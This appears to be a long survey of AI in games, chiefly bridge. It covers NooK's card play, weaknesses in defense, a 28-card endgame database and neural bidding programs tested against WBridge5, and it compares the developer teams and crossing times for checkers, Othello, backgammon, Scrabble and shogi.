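Noam Brown, a Meta researcher who had worked on poker programs, objected to headlines saying AI had beaten the champions at bridge. Vanian (2022), in *Artificial intelligence keeps beating humans at games*, quotes his two reasons. NooK did not bid, which Brown called the hardest part of the game, and it did not play with people, who adapt in ways a fixed program does not.

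The first objection limits what NooK won at, but only the second affects its result in card play. Suppose declarer is missing the queen, the jack and two low cards in a suit, plays the king, and sees East drop the queen or the jack. East may have had that card alone or both honors. If East chooses at random when holding both, declarer does best to assume West has the other honor, which is right about 65% of the time. If East always plays the queen from queen and jack, a declarer who knows this can be right 68% of the time. The gain is small, but similar choices come up often. A program can train against the same defenders for as long as its developers like, while the champions had only 100 deals to notice such habits.

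NooK was therefore superhuman at a narrow task, playing one contract against familiar computer defenders. It finished ahead of all eight champions, so it would probably also do well against human defenders, but how well is unknown.

### How good is the defense?

Defense has had no comparable test. Ginsberg found that GIB's error rate as a defender was also close to that of championship players, but he used the same double-dummy count, and copies of GIB played as its partner and opponents. The programs that defended in 2022 had won computer championships, but Brogan describes them as far weaker than champion players.

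Sampling itself causes one weakness in defense. When a defending program solves each sampled deal double-dummy, it assumes that its partner can also see all the cards. It may then choose a card that works only if its partner finds a play that no real partner could know to make. This is another case of strategy fusion, but here two players must choose without seeing each other's cards. Cazenave and Ventos left defense to future work.

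Programs also fail to use clues from other players' bids and plays. In one deal from *2019 deals*, a record of hands from a computer championship, defenders at both tables covered declarer's queen of hearts with the king, which let declarer take twelve tricks. Micro Bridge, one of the defending programs, would not have covered if it had been told that declarer held five hearts, and at its table declarer had bid the suit. The mistake lost only one IMP, but the same mistake could decide a bigger contract. Programs also miss such clues as declarer. In a deal given by Cazenave and Ventos, West's choice of leads shows that West can't have the queen of clubs, but GIB finesses West for it anyway.

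Programs can probably match or beat top players as declarer, at least in ordinary contracts, but they probably still defend less well than the best partnerships, though how much less is uncertain. *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (2024) reported that no program had yet been shown to outperform top players consistently at bridge as a whole.

### A database of 28-card endings

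Double-dummy solving has advanced further than any other part of computer bridge. In *Set-Based Retrograde Analysis*, Stone, Sturtevant and Schaeffer (2025) solved every ending in which each player has seven cards left. They worked backward from the end of the game, which is also how Schaeffer's checkers databases were built.

Programmers had not tried this before because bridge endings are easy to solve but extremely numerous. With two tricks left, a deal can play out in only 16 ways, but there are 1.9 × 10^12 such deals. With seven tricks left, there are 2 × 10^29 deals, or 10^30 counting the five choices of trumps. Only the order of the remaining cards matters, not their exact ranks. This and other symmetries reduce the total to 2 × 10^17, but storing each result separately would still take about 100 petabytes.

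The solution was to store sets, as in partition search:

1. Take a deal that the database doesn't yet cover, and find its value from the results with one trick fewer.
2. Replace low cards with x's, and check whether every deal that fits the new description has the same value.
3. Store the largest description that passes the test.
4. Move on to a deal outside all the stored sets.

A description can also say that either North or South has a certain card, which often merges several sets into one. The database has about 7 × 10^11 sets, the largest of which covers nearly 3 trillion deals, and takes up 1.4 tebibytes. The calculation took about 140 years of processor time and produced the largest endgame database for any game so far. A double-dummy solver that uses the database on a full deal can skip about 90% of its search.

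Stone and his colleagues plan to continue to all 52 cards. They consider the next step, 32 cards, possible with present technology, but it would take a lot of computation. Going from 24 cards to 28 multiplied the processor time by about 170. If the time grew by the same factor again, 32 cards would take more than 20,000 years of processor time, and five more steps would remain. Reaching 52 cards will probably require better methods as well as more computers.

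Even a complete database would not correct strategy fusion, because it would contain only the results of play with all the cards visible. Its main use would be in the auction, where a program could look up huge numbers of deals at once and measure how often a given agreement between partners leads to a good contract. Stone and colleagues name this as the purpose of their work.

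## Bidding with a partner in bridge

During the auction, each player has to learn about the other hands from a few calls. A complete database of double-dummy results would give a program the value of every contract on every deal, but it would not reveal the partner's cards. Programs have been slower to master bidding than card play, and nobody has yet shown that one bids better than the best human pairs.

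### A narrow channel

Bridge has 38 possible calls: 35 bids, pass, double and redouble. A bid names a level from one to seven and either a trump suit or no trumps. It commits the partnership to winning six more tricks than the level. Each bid must be higher than the last. Within a level, the order from lowest to highest is clubs, diamonds, hearts, spades and no trumps. A double raises the stakes on the opponents' bid, and a redouble raises them again.

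A player can hold any of 635 billion hands, far more than the calls can distinguish. If the dealer opens, the opponents always pass, and the partners bid no higher than four spades, each of the 19 bids up to that point is either in the sequence or not, which allows 2^19, or about 524,000, sequences. Even if the sequences described only one partner's hand, each would have to cover 1.2 million hands on average, and they have to describe both partners' hands.

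The partners mostly want to know whether they can make a game, a contract that earns a bonus of 300 or 500 points. Ten tricks with hearts or spades as trumps are enough, as are nine with no trumps. Contracts for 12 or 13 tricks, called slams, earn more.

### One auction

As organizer of the 2005 world championship for programs, Levy (2005), in *The 9th Annual World Computer-Bridge Championship*, described an auction by two copies of the program WBridge5. They held these cards:

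| Suit | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Spades | J | Q 10 7 6 |
| Hearts | 10 9 5 3 2 | K Q 4 |
| Diamonds | A K | 9 7 3 |
| Clubs | A Q 10 7 4 | 9 8 5 |

The opponents passed throughout. The meanings below are the usual ones, though they vary between partnerships.

| Call | What it tells the partner |
|---|---|
| East: one heart | at least five hearts and a better than average hand |
| West: two hearts | at least three hearts, but not much strength |
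| East: three clubs | extra strength and some clubs; asks whether West's hand is good enough for game |
| West: three hearts | no, it isn't |
| East: four hearts | East bids game anyway |

East's three clubs was not an offer to play with clubs as trumps, because the partners had already found enough hearts. It was a question, and East then ignored the answer. Levy estimated that game would make a little over 25% of the time after West declined. If the other team stops in three hearts, bidding game gains 6 IMPs when it makes and loses 5 when it fails by one trick. At 25%, the average result is

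0.25 × 6 − 0.75 × 5 = −2.25 IMPs.

Game would need about a 45% chance of success to be worth bidding. Levy blamed East's error on a faulty simulation. WBridge5 was lucky, since South led a club and East won eleven tricks. People playing the same cards in three world championship events bid four hearts at 29 of 66 tables and made it at 27 of those 29, so East's error was at least common.

### Why this is hard for a program

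Written bidding rules are often vague or contradictory. *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks* (Rong, Qin and An, 2019) gives the example of a hand with five clubs and five diamonds. One common rule is to open one diamond and bid clubs next. Another is never to bid a five-card club or diamond suit twice and always to open the longer of the two, but this doesn't cover suits of equal length. Human partners settle such cases by practicing together.

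Rong and his colleagues also measured whose cards matter most. They fixed two hands at a time, dealt the rest in 1,000 ways, and counted the tricks each side could win double-dummy. The standard deviation was usually above 1.5 tricks when the partner's cards changed, and usually below 1 when only the split between the opponents changed. A bidder should therefore concentrate on working out the partner's hand.

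But the opponents hear every call too. In a 2018 semifinal described on the website of the World Computer-Bridge Championship, Q-Plus Bridge bid six hearts against WBridge5, which held five hearts and was sure to win two tricks with them. WBridge5 doubled, which warned Q-Plus Bridge that the hearts were badly placed. Q-Plus Bridge moved to six no-trumps, made the contract and gained 14 IMPs, so WBridge5 would have done better to pass.

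Calls can also obstruct the opponents. *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information* (Tian, Gong and Jiang, 2020) explains that an opening bid of two hearts used to show a very strong hand. Most players now use it for a weak hand with many hearts, which is much more common. The bid takes up the opponents' bidding space before they can exchange information.

Changing a convention like this is difficult for a program that learns by small improvements, because both partners must change together. Here is a made-up example:

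| What the opener means by two hearts | How the partner reads it | Average effect, IMPs |
|---|---|---|
| strong | strong | 0 |
| weak | strong | −4 |
| strong | weak | −4 |
| weak | weak | +1 |

If the program changes only one partner's habits at a time, every change makes the results worse, so it keeps the old convention. This problem doesn't arise in the same way in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Lockhart, Burch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* that in such games, strategies that neither player can improve alone are already optimal.

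Two copies of a program trained together can develop any bidding code that works for them, including one no human partner would understand. Tournament rules restrict such codes and entitle opponents to know what each call means. Some human partnerships have hundreds of pages of notes on their bidding agreements. A neural network has no such notes, so its developers would have to work out what its bids mean before they could explain them to opponents.

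### Rule databases with simulation

GIB, WBridge5 and the Dutch program Jack combine written rules with simulation. Lockhart and colleagues explain that GIB chooses a call much as it chooses a card, by sampling the hidden hands. For each reasonable call, it uses its rules to predict the rest of the auction on every sampled deal. It then makes the call whose final contracts have the best total double-dummy score.

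Simulation can resolve conflicts between bidding rules, but it also magnifies their faults. If the rules are slightly too cautious, each partner expects the other to underbid and compensates by overbidding, so together they bid too high. A single mistake in the rules can do even more damage. Ginsberg imagined a set of rules that gives a foolish reply whenever somebody bids seven diamonds. The simulation would keep recommending seven diamonds, on the assumption that real opponents would reply the same way. GIB needed extra safeguards against such errors.

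### Networks and self-play

In *Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Yeh and Lin trained neural networks that outscored WBridge5 in a simplified auction, where the opponents always passed and the partners could make at most five bids. These restrictions removed most of the difficulty of bidding. In the expert games that Rong and colleagues collected, more than 83% of auctions had more than five calls.

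Rong's group removed both restrictions. One network in their program estimated the chance that the partner held each card, and another used those estimates to choose a call. Both learned from about a million expert games and then from self-play on 2 million random deals. The program beat a version without the estimates by about 1.1 IMPs per deal.

Gong, Jiang and Tian reported in 2019 that a network could beat WBridge5 after learning only from self-play. A year later they added joint policy search, which tries changing how both partners play at once and keeps the changes that improve their joint result. To save time, it calculates the effect of a change using only the situations where a player would now act differently. They tested it on a small game in which one player sees a number from 0 to 127 and sends seven yes-or-no signals, and the partner has to name the number. A perfect code exists,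 but a standard learning method got only 2% of answers right. Another got 85%, and joint policy search raised that to 100%. The search can't make the partners' results worse in a purely cooperative game, but this isn't guaranteed in bridge.

Lockhart's group at DeepMind trained a network on a million deals bid by WBridge5. It learned to predict WBridge5's calls with 94% accuracy, then improved through repeated rounds of simulation and training. *Bridge Bidding via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Belief Monte Carlo Search* (2024) also combined learning from examples, self-play and simulation during the auction. In *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI*, Haruka Kita's group trained a network on the same WBridge5 deals that Lockhart's group used. They then had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which kept it from losing the ability to beat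 them.

All these programs played WBridge5:

| Program | How it learned | Deals | IMPs per deal | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and colleagues | expert games, self-play | 64 | +0.25 | not given |
| Gong, Jiang and Tian | self-play | 64 | +0.41 | 0.27 |
| Tian and colleagues | self-play, joint policy search | 1,000 | +0.63 | 0.22 |
| Lockhart and colleagues | WBridge5's deals, simulation | 10,000 | +0.85 | 0.05 |
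| *Bridge Bidding via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Belief Monte Carlo Search* | examples, self-play, simulation | – | +0.98 | – |
| Kita's group | WBridge5's deals, self-play | 1,000 | +1.24 | 0.19 |

The two 64-deal tests are too small to prove much. The standard error in Kita's test implies that results varied by about 6 IMPs per deal. With that much variation, 64 deals would give a standard error of 0.75, so even the 0.27 in the second row looks too small. The later results clearly show that networks can outscore WBridge5. It is less certain that Kita's network was better than Lockhart's, because the difference is only about two standard errors and the tests used different scoring conditions. Kita's code page, *brl*, lists a published version of the network at +0.88.

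### What beating WBridge5 shows about experts

These margins are large by human standards. Tian and colleagues put the difference between a top professional team and an advanced amateur team at about 1.5 IMPs per deal. If WBridge5 bid as well as an advanced amateur, the best networks would be close to professional level. But nobody has measured WBridge5's bidding on that scale, and Kita's group question whether it is still a strong enough opponent.

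The test conditions may also explain part of the margin. Most of these tests scored the final contract double-dummy, with no card play. Double-dummy scoring is a fairly good substitute for real play, since Rong's group found that it matched the number of tricks experts won on 55% of deals and came within one trick on more than 90%. However, the networks trained for this kind of scoring, while WBridge5 bids for real play.

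A bigger concern is that the researchers ignored the disclosure rules. A network could gain by using bids that WBridge5 misunderstood, which would be illegal in a real match. Lockhart's group checked for this by looking at the roughly 20% of deals on which one side never bid, where neither program could exploit the other's misunderstandings. Their network still gained 0.37 IMPs per deal, so its advantage was partly genuine, although this result is weak evidence about auctions in which both sides bid.

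They also tested a version trained to cooperate with WBridge5. One of the researchers, an expert player, bid 32 deals with each program as partner. The network did better by 0.97 IMPs per deal, but the standard error was 0.76, so the difference could easily be luck. The expert found that the network kept to the agreed system and preferred simple auctions, which leave less room for misunderstanding. None of the tests in the table was a full match against leading human pairs.

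### The world championship for programs

The American Contract Bridge League started the World Computer-Bridge Championship in 1997 to encourage better programs, and the World Bridge Federation later joined it. Each team consists of four copies of one program. In 2005, developers had to submit a description of their bidding system a month ahead so that their competitors could program defenses against it.

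Jack won four titles in a row before WBridge5 beat it 136–67 in the 2005 final. WBridge5 won again in 2007 and 2008, and every year from 2016 to 2018. Nine programs entered in 2018. The organizers noted that newcomers usually struggle because their developers work on card play and neglect bidding. The ACBL reported that Micro Bridge beat Synrey Bridge 120–35 in the 2019 final.

The titles are weak evidence of which program was best. The standard deviation is 6 IMPs per deal, so luck typically moves the score of a 64-deal final by 48 IMPs. Even Micro Bridge's 85-IMP win was less than twice that. In the 2005 qualifying round, Blue Chip Bridge finished last but beat WBridge5, the eventual champion.

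Levy compared the programs with human world championship players on four of the 2005 deals. On one, two of the six programs bid a slam, about the same proportion as among the human experts. On another, the programs had fewer disasters than the experts. He still considered bidding and defense their weakest areas. Four deals are too few to establish how well the programs bid, but they suggest that the programs already bid sensibly on many ordinary hands.

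In the 2026 discussion *Has AI solved Bridge AI*, one player wrote that the championship seemed to have lost momentum and that the companies behind the main online platforms had not entered recent events.

### Robots on online platforms

Most people now encounter bridge programs online. GIB is the standard robot on Bridge Base Online, which also offers Argine and an experimental program called ACBL Ben. According to the site's page *AI and Bridge*, Ben learned from 100 million hands played in ACBL pair games on the platform.

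Nothing suggests that Argine, GIB or Ben bids at expert level. Argine's high ranking on Funbridge comes from play against app users. The player who started the 2026 discussion had seen champions lose to Argine 40–45% of the time, but suspected that most were not playing very seriously. Someone else asked whether the champions had had strong partners. Another player pointed out that Funbridge and Bridge Base Online have the same owner, and that the owner would have little reason to keep GIB if Argine were clearly better. In older tests, Ben reportedly lost to an advanced version of GIB, mostly by small margins, and it also makes odd mistakes. These are players' recollections, so they deserve limited weight.

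### Bidding programs written by a language model

In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash write and repeatedly revise programs for many games, including bridge. The model wrote a general search method and a set of rules for each game. The researchers kept the versions that scored best, repeated the process five times, and tested the results against the bridge program WBridge5.

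| Program | Deals won | Average loss per deal, in points |
|---|---|---|
| search with the model's own rules | 10–16% | 1,930–2,085 |
| search with a small neural network | about 5% | 1,253–1,412 |

These results are terrible, since a side that loses 1,900 points on a single deal loses 18 IMPs. Much of the first program's average loss came from one of the five attempts, which lost more than 5,000 points per deal. Its rules rewarded bids in a suit but set no upper limit, so it kept bidding until it had promised all thirteen tricks. The best attempt won up to 37% of deals and lost 439 points on average.

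The researchers were looking for a search method that works in any game, so their result doesn't measure how well a language model could bid if trained for bridge. No one seems to have published a test of 2026's general-purpose models playing bridge. One player in the 2026 discussion had asked ChatGPT to analyze some hands, but couldn't tell whether its answers were accurate or just flattering.

### Why has progress been slow?

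*Set-Based Retrograde Analysis* claims that there has been virtually no progress in bidding in more than 25 years. The margins over WBridge5 suggest this is too harsh, but the lack of any demonstration against experts still needs explaining.

A shortage of data is the least convincing reason. Researchers have a million expert games, a million deals from WBridge5 and, in Ben's case, 100 million hands from club-style events. Many human pairs use different systems, so the same bid can mean different things in different records. Lockhart's method needed examples from a single system, but WBridge5 is free and can produce as many of those as anyone wants.

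Disclosure rules don't explain much either, because researchers ignored them. The rules may be why these networks don't enter tournaments, though, since developers would have to describe a bidding system that exists only as millions of weights.

Money is harder to rule out, and a comparison with Stratego helps. In this two-player board game, each side arranges 40 pieces whose identities the opponent can't see, so players face a lot of hidden information but have no partner. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that a program called Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, by 15 games to 1 with four draws. An equal player would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games about once in 3,900 attempts.

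Ataraxos learned by playing 163 million games against itself. A second network estimated the opponent's hidden pieces, much as Rong's network estimated the partner's cards, and the program used those estimates to look ahead. Training used 16 graphics processors for a week and four more for four days. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) puts the total cost at a few thousand dollars. The Ataraxos team estimated that training DeepNash, an earlier and weaker Stratego program from DeepMind, would have cost at least $3 million.

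Similar evidence comes from Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report training a program on four graphics processors for a week. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

So hidden information alone doesn't stop a program from becoming superhuman, and neither does a small budget. The obvious remaining difference is the partner, and the training results fit this explanation. According to *brl*, a network that only imitated WBridge5 lost to it by 0.56 IMPs per deal, and one that learned only from self-play lost by 0.64. A network trained by imitation and then self-play won by 0.88. Self-play apparently works well once the partners share a bidding system, but has trouble producing a good one from scratch. Gong's 2019 result contradicts this,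 but Kita's group could not reproduce it despite extensive attempts.

A partner can't be the whole explanation, however. A team of identical programs doesn't need to understand human bidding, only to explain its own, and starting from an existing bidding system already avoids much of the difficulty. Bridge has lacked a sustained effort like the one behind Ataraxos, whose developers wrote a fast simulator and tested the finished program against a champion. Bridge researchers mostly went no further than the auction and tests against WBridge5. A player in the 2026 discussion suspected that world-class programs were possible but that there was "just not enough financial interest". The Stratego result suggests that the computing might now be cheap, but somebody would still have to build a complete program, document its bidding system and persuade leading pairs to play it over hundreds of deals.

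## The teams and machines behind the programs

In the other games, most of the programs that caught up with the champions were each written by one or two people, so a program that could beat the best bridge pairs might not take many people to build. In this table, (e) marks an estimate, and the other entries come from the developers' accounts or other records.

| Program | Main developers | Years of work | Employer or funder | Match hardware |
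|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinook | 4 in 1992, plus part-time help | 1989–1996 | University of Alberta, research grants, Silicon Graphics | 16 processors (1994) |
| Logistello | 1 | 1991–1998 | University of Paderborn (e), then NEC | one PC |
| TD-Gammon | 1 | 1991–1998 | IBM | one workstation (e) |
| Maven | 1 | 1986–1998 (e) | none at first, later Hasbro | one PC (e) |
| Quackle | 2 | about 2 before its 2006 match (e) | none | one PC (e) |
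| Bonanza | 1 | 2004–2007 | none, spare-time work | one PC (e) |
| Ponanza | 1 at first (e) | at least 2013–2017 | private project (e) | one six-core processor (2014) |
| NooK | 2 founders and a small staff (e) | 2018–2022 (e) | NukkAI, a start-up | unknown |

Only Chinook was a university project throughout. Buro began Logistello as a doctoral student and finished it at NEC's research institute in Princeton. Tesauro worked for IBM. Hoki worked at a university, but as a chemist. According to the Milken Institute's *Jean-Baptiste Fantun*, NooK came from a company that the AI researcher Véronique Ventos founded with Fantun, a mathematics professor and one of France's best bridge players.

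### Chinook's outside help

*One Jump Ahead* (Schaeffer, 2009) traces Chinook to a lunch in the winter of 1988, when two colleagues asked Schaeffer what had happened to computer checkers. He had been writing chess programs for about ten years. One of them, Phoenix, had tied for first place in the 1986 world computer chess championship, running on up to thirty computers. But it finished in the middle of the field in 1989, and IBM was about to hire the team behind the new champion. Schaeffer could not match IBM's money, but he saw a "scientific void" and a chance to win in checkers.

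He started work on June 2, 1989, two days after the chess championship ended. That year, Chinook won the checkers event at a tournament for programs in London, according to the International Computer Games Association. He could work this fast because he already knew how to build a strong game-playing program.

He knew little about checkers, however, and called himself a novice at best. The University of Alberta's *Authors* credits Norman Treloar with most of the program's checkers knowledge and Martin Bryant, an independent programmer in Britain, with most of its opening library. Treloar's other work was on ozone depletion and climate. Paul Lu made the search run on several processors, and Robert Lake built most of the endgame databases. The University of Alberta's *Thank You* names twelve people who worked on Chinook and twelve checkers players who helped, including Tinsley.

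Silicon Graphics sponsored the 1992 London match and provided a $300,000 computer with eight processors, which let Chinook search up to two ply deeper than before. The prize was only $10,000, of which the winner received $6,000. For the 1994 match, Silicon Graphics supplied a machine with 16 processors, a gigabyte of memory and ten gigabytes of disk space.

The borrowed computers helped, but their speed still limited Chinook. In game 5 in London, it made a losing move that it would have rejected after a few more minutes of searching. Schaeffer believed that Chinook would have drawn the game on a computer twice as fast, but he called the point silly because enough searching would correct any mistake.

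### Logistello and Deep Blue

Murakami played Logistello three months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Buro compared the two matches in *Frequently asked questions about the match*, and the table adds team sizes and details of Deep Blue's hardware.

| | Logistello | Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Prize money | $4,000 | $1.1 million |
| Developers | 1 | at least 6 |
| Computer | one PC | 30 processors and 480 chess chips |
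| Positions a second | 160,000 | over 200 million |
| Search depth | about 13 ply or more | about 13 ply or more |

The count of six comes from a team photograph in the Computer History Museum's *IBM Deep Blue Team*, so others may also have worked on the program. The museum says IBM paid for the project to promote its image as a leader in computing and hoped the research would help with complex problems in business and science. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, wrote that anyone willing to spend the money could build a machine more than a hundred times faster.

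Deep Blue examined at least 1,250 times as many positions a second as Logistello, yet Buro considered their search depths comparable. The number of legal moves explains why. A typical position has about 35 in chess and 10 in Othello. With perfect move ordering, the number of final positions in a 13-ply search is roughly the number of moves to the power of 6.5, so the chess search is larger by a factor of

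(35 / 10)^6.5 ≈ 3,400.

Deep Blue used most of its extra speed to reach a search depth that an Othello program could reach on a PC. An Othello programmer could compete at the top without the sponsor's supercomputer that a chess programmer probably needed in 1997.

Buro used more than the match computer for Logistello. Other computers extended its opening book, and he trained it on 17 million positions. In the laboratory, it also ran on a DEC Alpha that searched 280,000 positions a second. The University of Alberta also used more than a match computer for checkers, and sometimes had hundreds of computers working on the proof.

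### Maven's lone programmer

Brian Sheppard had no team or sponsor when he began Maven. Much of his early work was typing in the word list. He invented a shorthand in which "v assert -or -ors" stood for six words: ASSERT, ASSERTED, ASSERTING, ASSERTS, ASSERTOR and ASSERTORS. This halved the typing, but entering and checking the words still took him several months. The dictionary for Scrabble players had main entries only for words of up to eight letters, so he went through a general dictionary for longer ones. Years later, he compared his list with one that someone else had typed independently. Today a programmer can get the list from a players' association.

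Sheppard thought he might have been lucky not to know any experts, because by his account almost every rule they followed before Maven has turned out to be wrong. Once Maven was strong, he compared its moves with experts' moves and published its comments on games to see how the experts would respond.

He sold copies to Scrabble players and later licensed Maven to Hasbro, whose games software division employed him as director of technology. NASPA (2009), the North American players' association, says Maven went off the market when Hasbro acquired the rights. Hasbro sold a version on CD-ROM for a time. John O'Laughlin, who later wrote Quackle with Jason Katz-Brown, recalls in CoCo's *Scrabbler Q&A* that the CD-ROM version seemed to use only Maven's basic method. Players passed the full program around illicitly, but O'Laughlin could not test his own ideas without the source code, so he decided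 to write a new program.

### Why one or two people were enough

Published methods and shared code saved these programmers a lot of work. Sheppard said he had read nearly every paper ever written on search, which is how he knew of the B* method he used for endgames. Schaeffer learned chess programming from Ribbit, a complete program that its author, Ron Hansen, gave him. He translated it into another programming language for his master's thesis, which forced him to understand every detail. In bridge, Cazenave and Ventos used a fast double-dummy solver that Bo Haglund wrote and made public.

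Researchers could also easily test whether a program had improved. Logistello played in 23 international tournaments in four years, finishing first in 17 and second in five, according to *About the players*. Bridge researchers test their programs against WBridge5, which is free. Ginsberg had early versions of GIB play thousands of deals against people on OKBridge, an online club with about 15,000 members, where they ranked close to the average.

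Such tests can't show how a program compares with the best humans, so programmers also needed experts who were willing to play. Tinsley could have refused to face Chinook, and the checkers federations would have supported him. In 1998 two bridge world champions, Zia Mahmood and Michael Rosenberg, played a 14-deal demonstration match against GIB and won by only 6.4 IMPs. Shogi programmers had much less access to top professionals.

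### Bugs and abandoned work

With so few people checking the code, serious errors could go unnoticed. Schaeffer wrote in *Prelude to Disaster* that Chinook was "plagued with bugs" a few months before its 1992 match against Tinsley. At the U.S. championship the week before that match, Chinook lost its first two matches, and the second loss exposed a major, long-standing error. After the team fixed it, Chinook won its next five matches and drew the last. Schaeffer was convinced that the match against Tinsley would have been no contest if the error had remained.

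Repairs could also introduce new errors. The team introduced the mistake that cost Chinook a game against Lafferty in 1994 while fixing another fault shortly before the match. Warren Smith, an NEC researcher who was using the code for his own work, found the mistake two months after the game.

Logistello had similar problems. In November 1996 Buro fixed a major bug in how the program estimated its pattern tables, and the new version won 57% of its games against the old one, a gain of about 50 rating points. In 2002, five years after the Murakami match, another programmer, Stéphane Nicolet, found a bug in the Multi-ProbCut code. By then Buro could hardly tell which of his files the program still used.

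A project that depends on one person can also stop when that person loses interest or needs a job. Before Quackle, O'Laughlin advised a graduate student, Brian Wickman, on a Scrabble program called Landau. Wickman dropped it after finishing his thesis, and O'Laughlin started over. He had almost no paid work during his first five months on Quackle. After the release, he didn't much enjoy fixing bugs without pay, and he blamed this for the program's slow progress. The release notes from Quackle (2019) show a gap of more than three years between versions 0.96 and 0.97. O'Laughlin had expected a younger programmer to replace Quackle with something better, but said in the interview that nobody had.

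Bridge researchers depend heavily on one programmer, Yves Costel, who wrote WBridge5 and has not released its source code. Lockhart and colleagues had to consult other publications for hints about how the program works.

### Counting the years of active work

Every year counts equally toward a crossing time, whether a whole team was working on the game or nobody was. For checkers, the 45 years from Strachey's program to the better date for superhuman play divide as follows, though the boundaries are estimates.

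| Period | Main work on strong programs | Active years |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–1970 | Strachey, then Samuel | 19 |
| 1970–1976 | almost none | 0 |
| 1976–1980 | the Duke program | 4 |
| 1980–1989 | a few independent programmers | 0 |
| 1989–1996 | Chinook | 7 |

That makes about 30 active years. Bryant and others were writing checkers programs in the 1980s, and Chinook faced five other entrants in London in 1989. Counting that whole decade would raise the total to 39. Starting the first gap in 1967, when Samuel published his last major paper on the program, would instead lower the total to 27.

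The false belief that Samuel's program had become good enough to compete with the world's best checkers players probably lengthened the gap. Schaeffer shared this belief and repeated it to his colleagues when they asked about checkers at that lunch.

For bridge, the answer depends much more on what counts as active. Programs have had their own world championship since 1997, or 1996 according to Cazenave and colleagues. It was held in most years up to 2019, so by a loose definition bridge has had at least 20 active years out of the 29 from 1997 to 2026. But programs can compete every year without improving much, and Cazenave and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the best programs were still closer to good amateurs than to professionals.

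A stricter count includes only the periods when researchers were publishing substantially new methods. Ginsberg's work on GIB accounts for about four years, from 1997 to 2001. A second period began in 2016 with *Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* and has lasted about ten years. The total is roughly 14 years but could easily be off by several, because researchers did some work in between and commercial programmers rarely published theirs. It is also a minimum, since bridge programs have not reached superhuman play.

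### Work that others had paid for

The small numbers in the first table leave out a lot of earlier work. Plaat writes that Schaeffer took up checkers because he believed the technology for a world-class program already existed. Chess researchers had developed much of it while hardly anyone was working on checkers. NooK also built on earlier work. NukkAI was four years old when it held its challenge, but Brogan reports that Muggleton's group had developed the underlying learning method over twenty years. Vanian adds that the company also used a variant of an existing search technique. Computer makers had paid to develop the processors, which the programmers could then buy cheaply or borrow.

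This means that a team's size is not a full measure of what superhuman play required, and that the idle years in checkers were not entirely wasted. If Schaeffer's group had started in 1979, it would probably have finished less than ten years earlier, because its computers would have been slower and lacked the storage for large endgame databases. Chinook's databases for the 1992 match took up two gigabytes even after compression.

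The objection applies less to Scrabble. Sheppard used other people's search methods but had to supply the word list and tile values himself.

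## How long each crossing took, and why

Programs took almost 40 years to go from beginner level to superhuman play in checkers, and perhaps as long in shogi. Othello and backgammon took roughly 20. These figures include years when hardly anyone was working on the game, and most of the dates they rest on could be wrong by several years.

### What existing lists give

The main estimates of crossing times come from AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the pace of AI progress. It puts checkers at more than 30 years and, by comparison, chess at about 50. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, puts Go at more than 30 years, from before 1987 to 2017. Of the six games, only checkers is on the list of pages in AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* (2022).

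In its full entry for checkers, AI Impacts dates beginner level to about 1956, or at least before 1961, and superhuman play to 1994, a gap of about 38 years, or at least 33. The group doubted its Wikipedia data and could not tell how well Samuel's early programs played or how good Robert Nealey was. The 1961 limit is also odd, because the evidence for it is the game against Nealey, which took place in 1962. Samuel's own work gives a better limit, since by 1959 he had rated one version of his program a better-than-average novice.

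AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives a different figure for checkers, about 40 years. It counts from a 1952 program that could supposedly challenge a respectable amateur to 1994, when Chinook supposedly beat the second-highest-rated player ever. Both claims are doubtful. Samuel rated his program below that amateur level seven years later, and Chinook's 1994 match against Don Lafferty ended in a draw, so the two totals are close mainly by luck.

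Other lists disagree even more. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* dates human-level Othello to 1980, but under that date it describes BILL's win over Brian Rose in 1989 and Logistello's match in 1997. It dates human-level checkers to 1995, when Chinook was already defending its title.

### The six games in one table

The last column gives the shortest and longest likely crossing times. The shortest runs from the latest likely date for beginner level to the earliest likely date for superhuman play, and the longest runs from the earliest likely beginner date to the latest likely superhuman date.

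| Game | First program | Beginner level | Strong amateur or expert | First win over a champion | Superhuman | Crossing time, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1951, Strachey | 1956–1959, television demonstration to Samuel's rating | 1977, Duke program won a game against Lowder | 1992, Chinook won two games against Tinsley | 1996, top rating and clear lead in results | 37–40 |
| Othello | by 1980, tournament with six programs | 1973–1980, game's release to The Moor's win | 1981, IAGO impressed the world champion | 1980, The Moor won a game against Inoue | 1993–1997, Logistello's first title to the Murakami match | 13–24 |
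| Backgammon | 1974, Berliner began BKG | 1974–1979, weak early versions to intermediate play | 1991, TD-Gammon came close to leading players | 1979, BKG won a short match against Villa | 1995–1998, three-ply TD-Gammon to the Davis series | 16–24 |
| Scrabble | 1977, Shapiro's group | 1977–1983, small vocabulary to full word list | 1983, Appel and Jacobson's program found every play | 1996, Boys lost a match | 1998 or later, Maven's matches were too short to settle it | 15–49 |
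| Shogi | 1974, Takizawa's group | 1974–1985, first full games to kyu level | 1995, Iida's rating of strong 1-dan | 2017, Ponanza beat the reigning Meijin | 2016–2017, ratings and AlphaZero's result | 31–43 |
| Bridge, card play | early 1960s, double-dummy solver | by 1997, just below an average club player | 1998, GIB came twelfth in the par contest | 2022, NooK as declarer only | open, no good test of defense | at least 29 |
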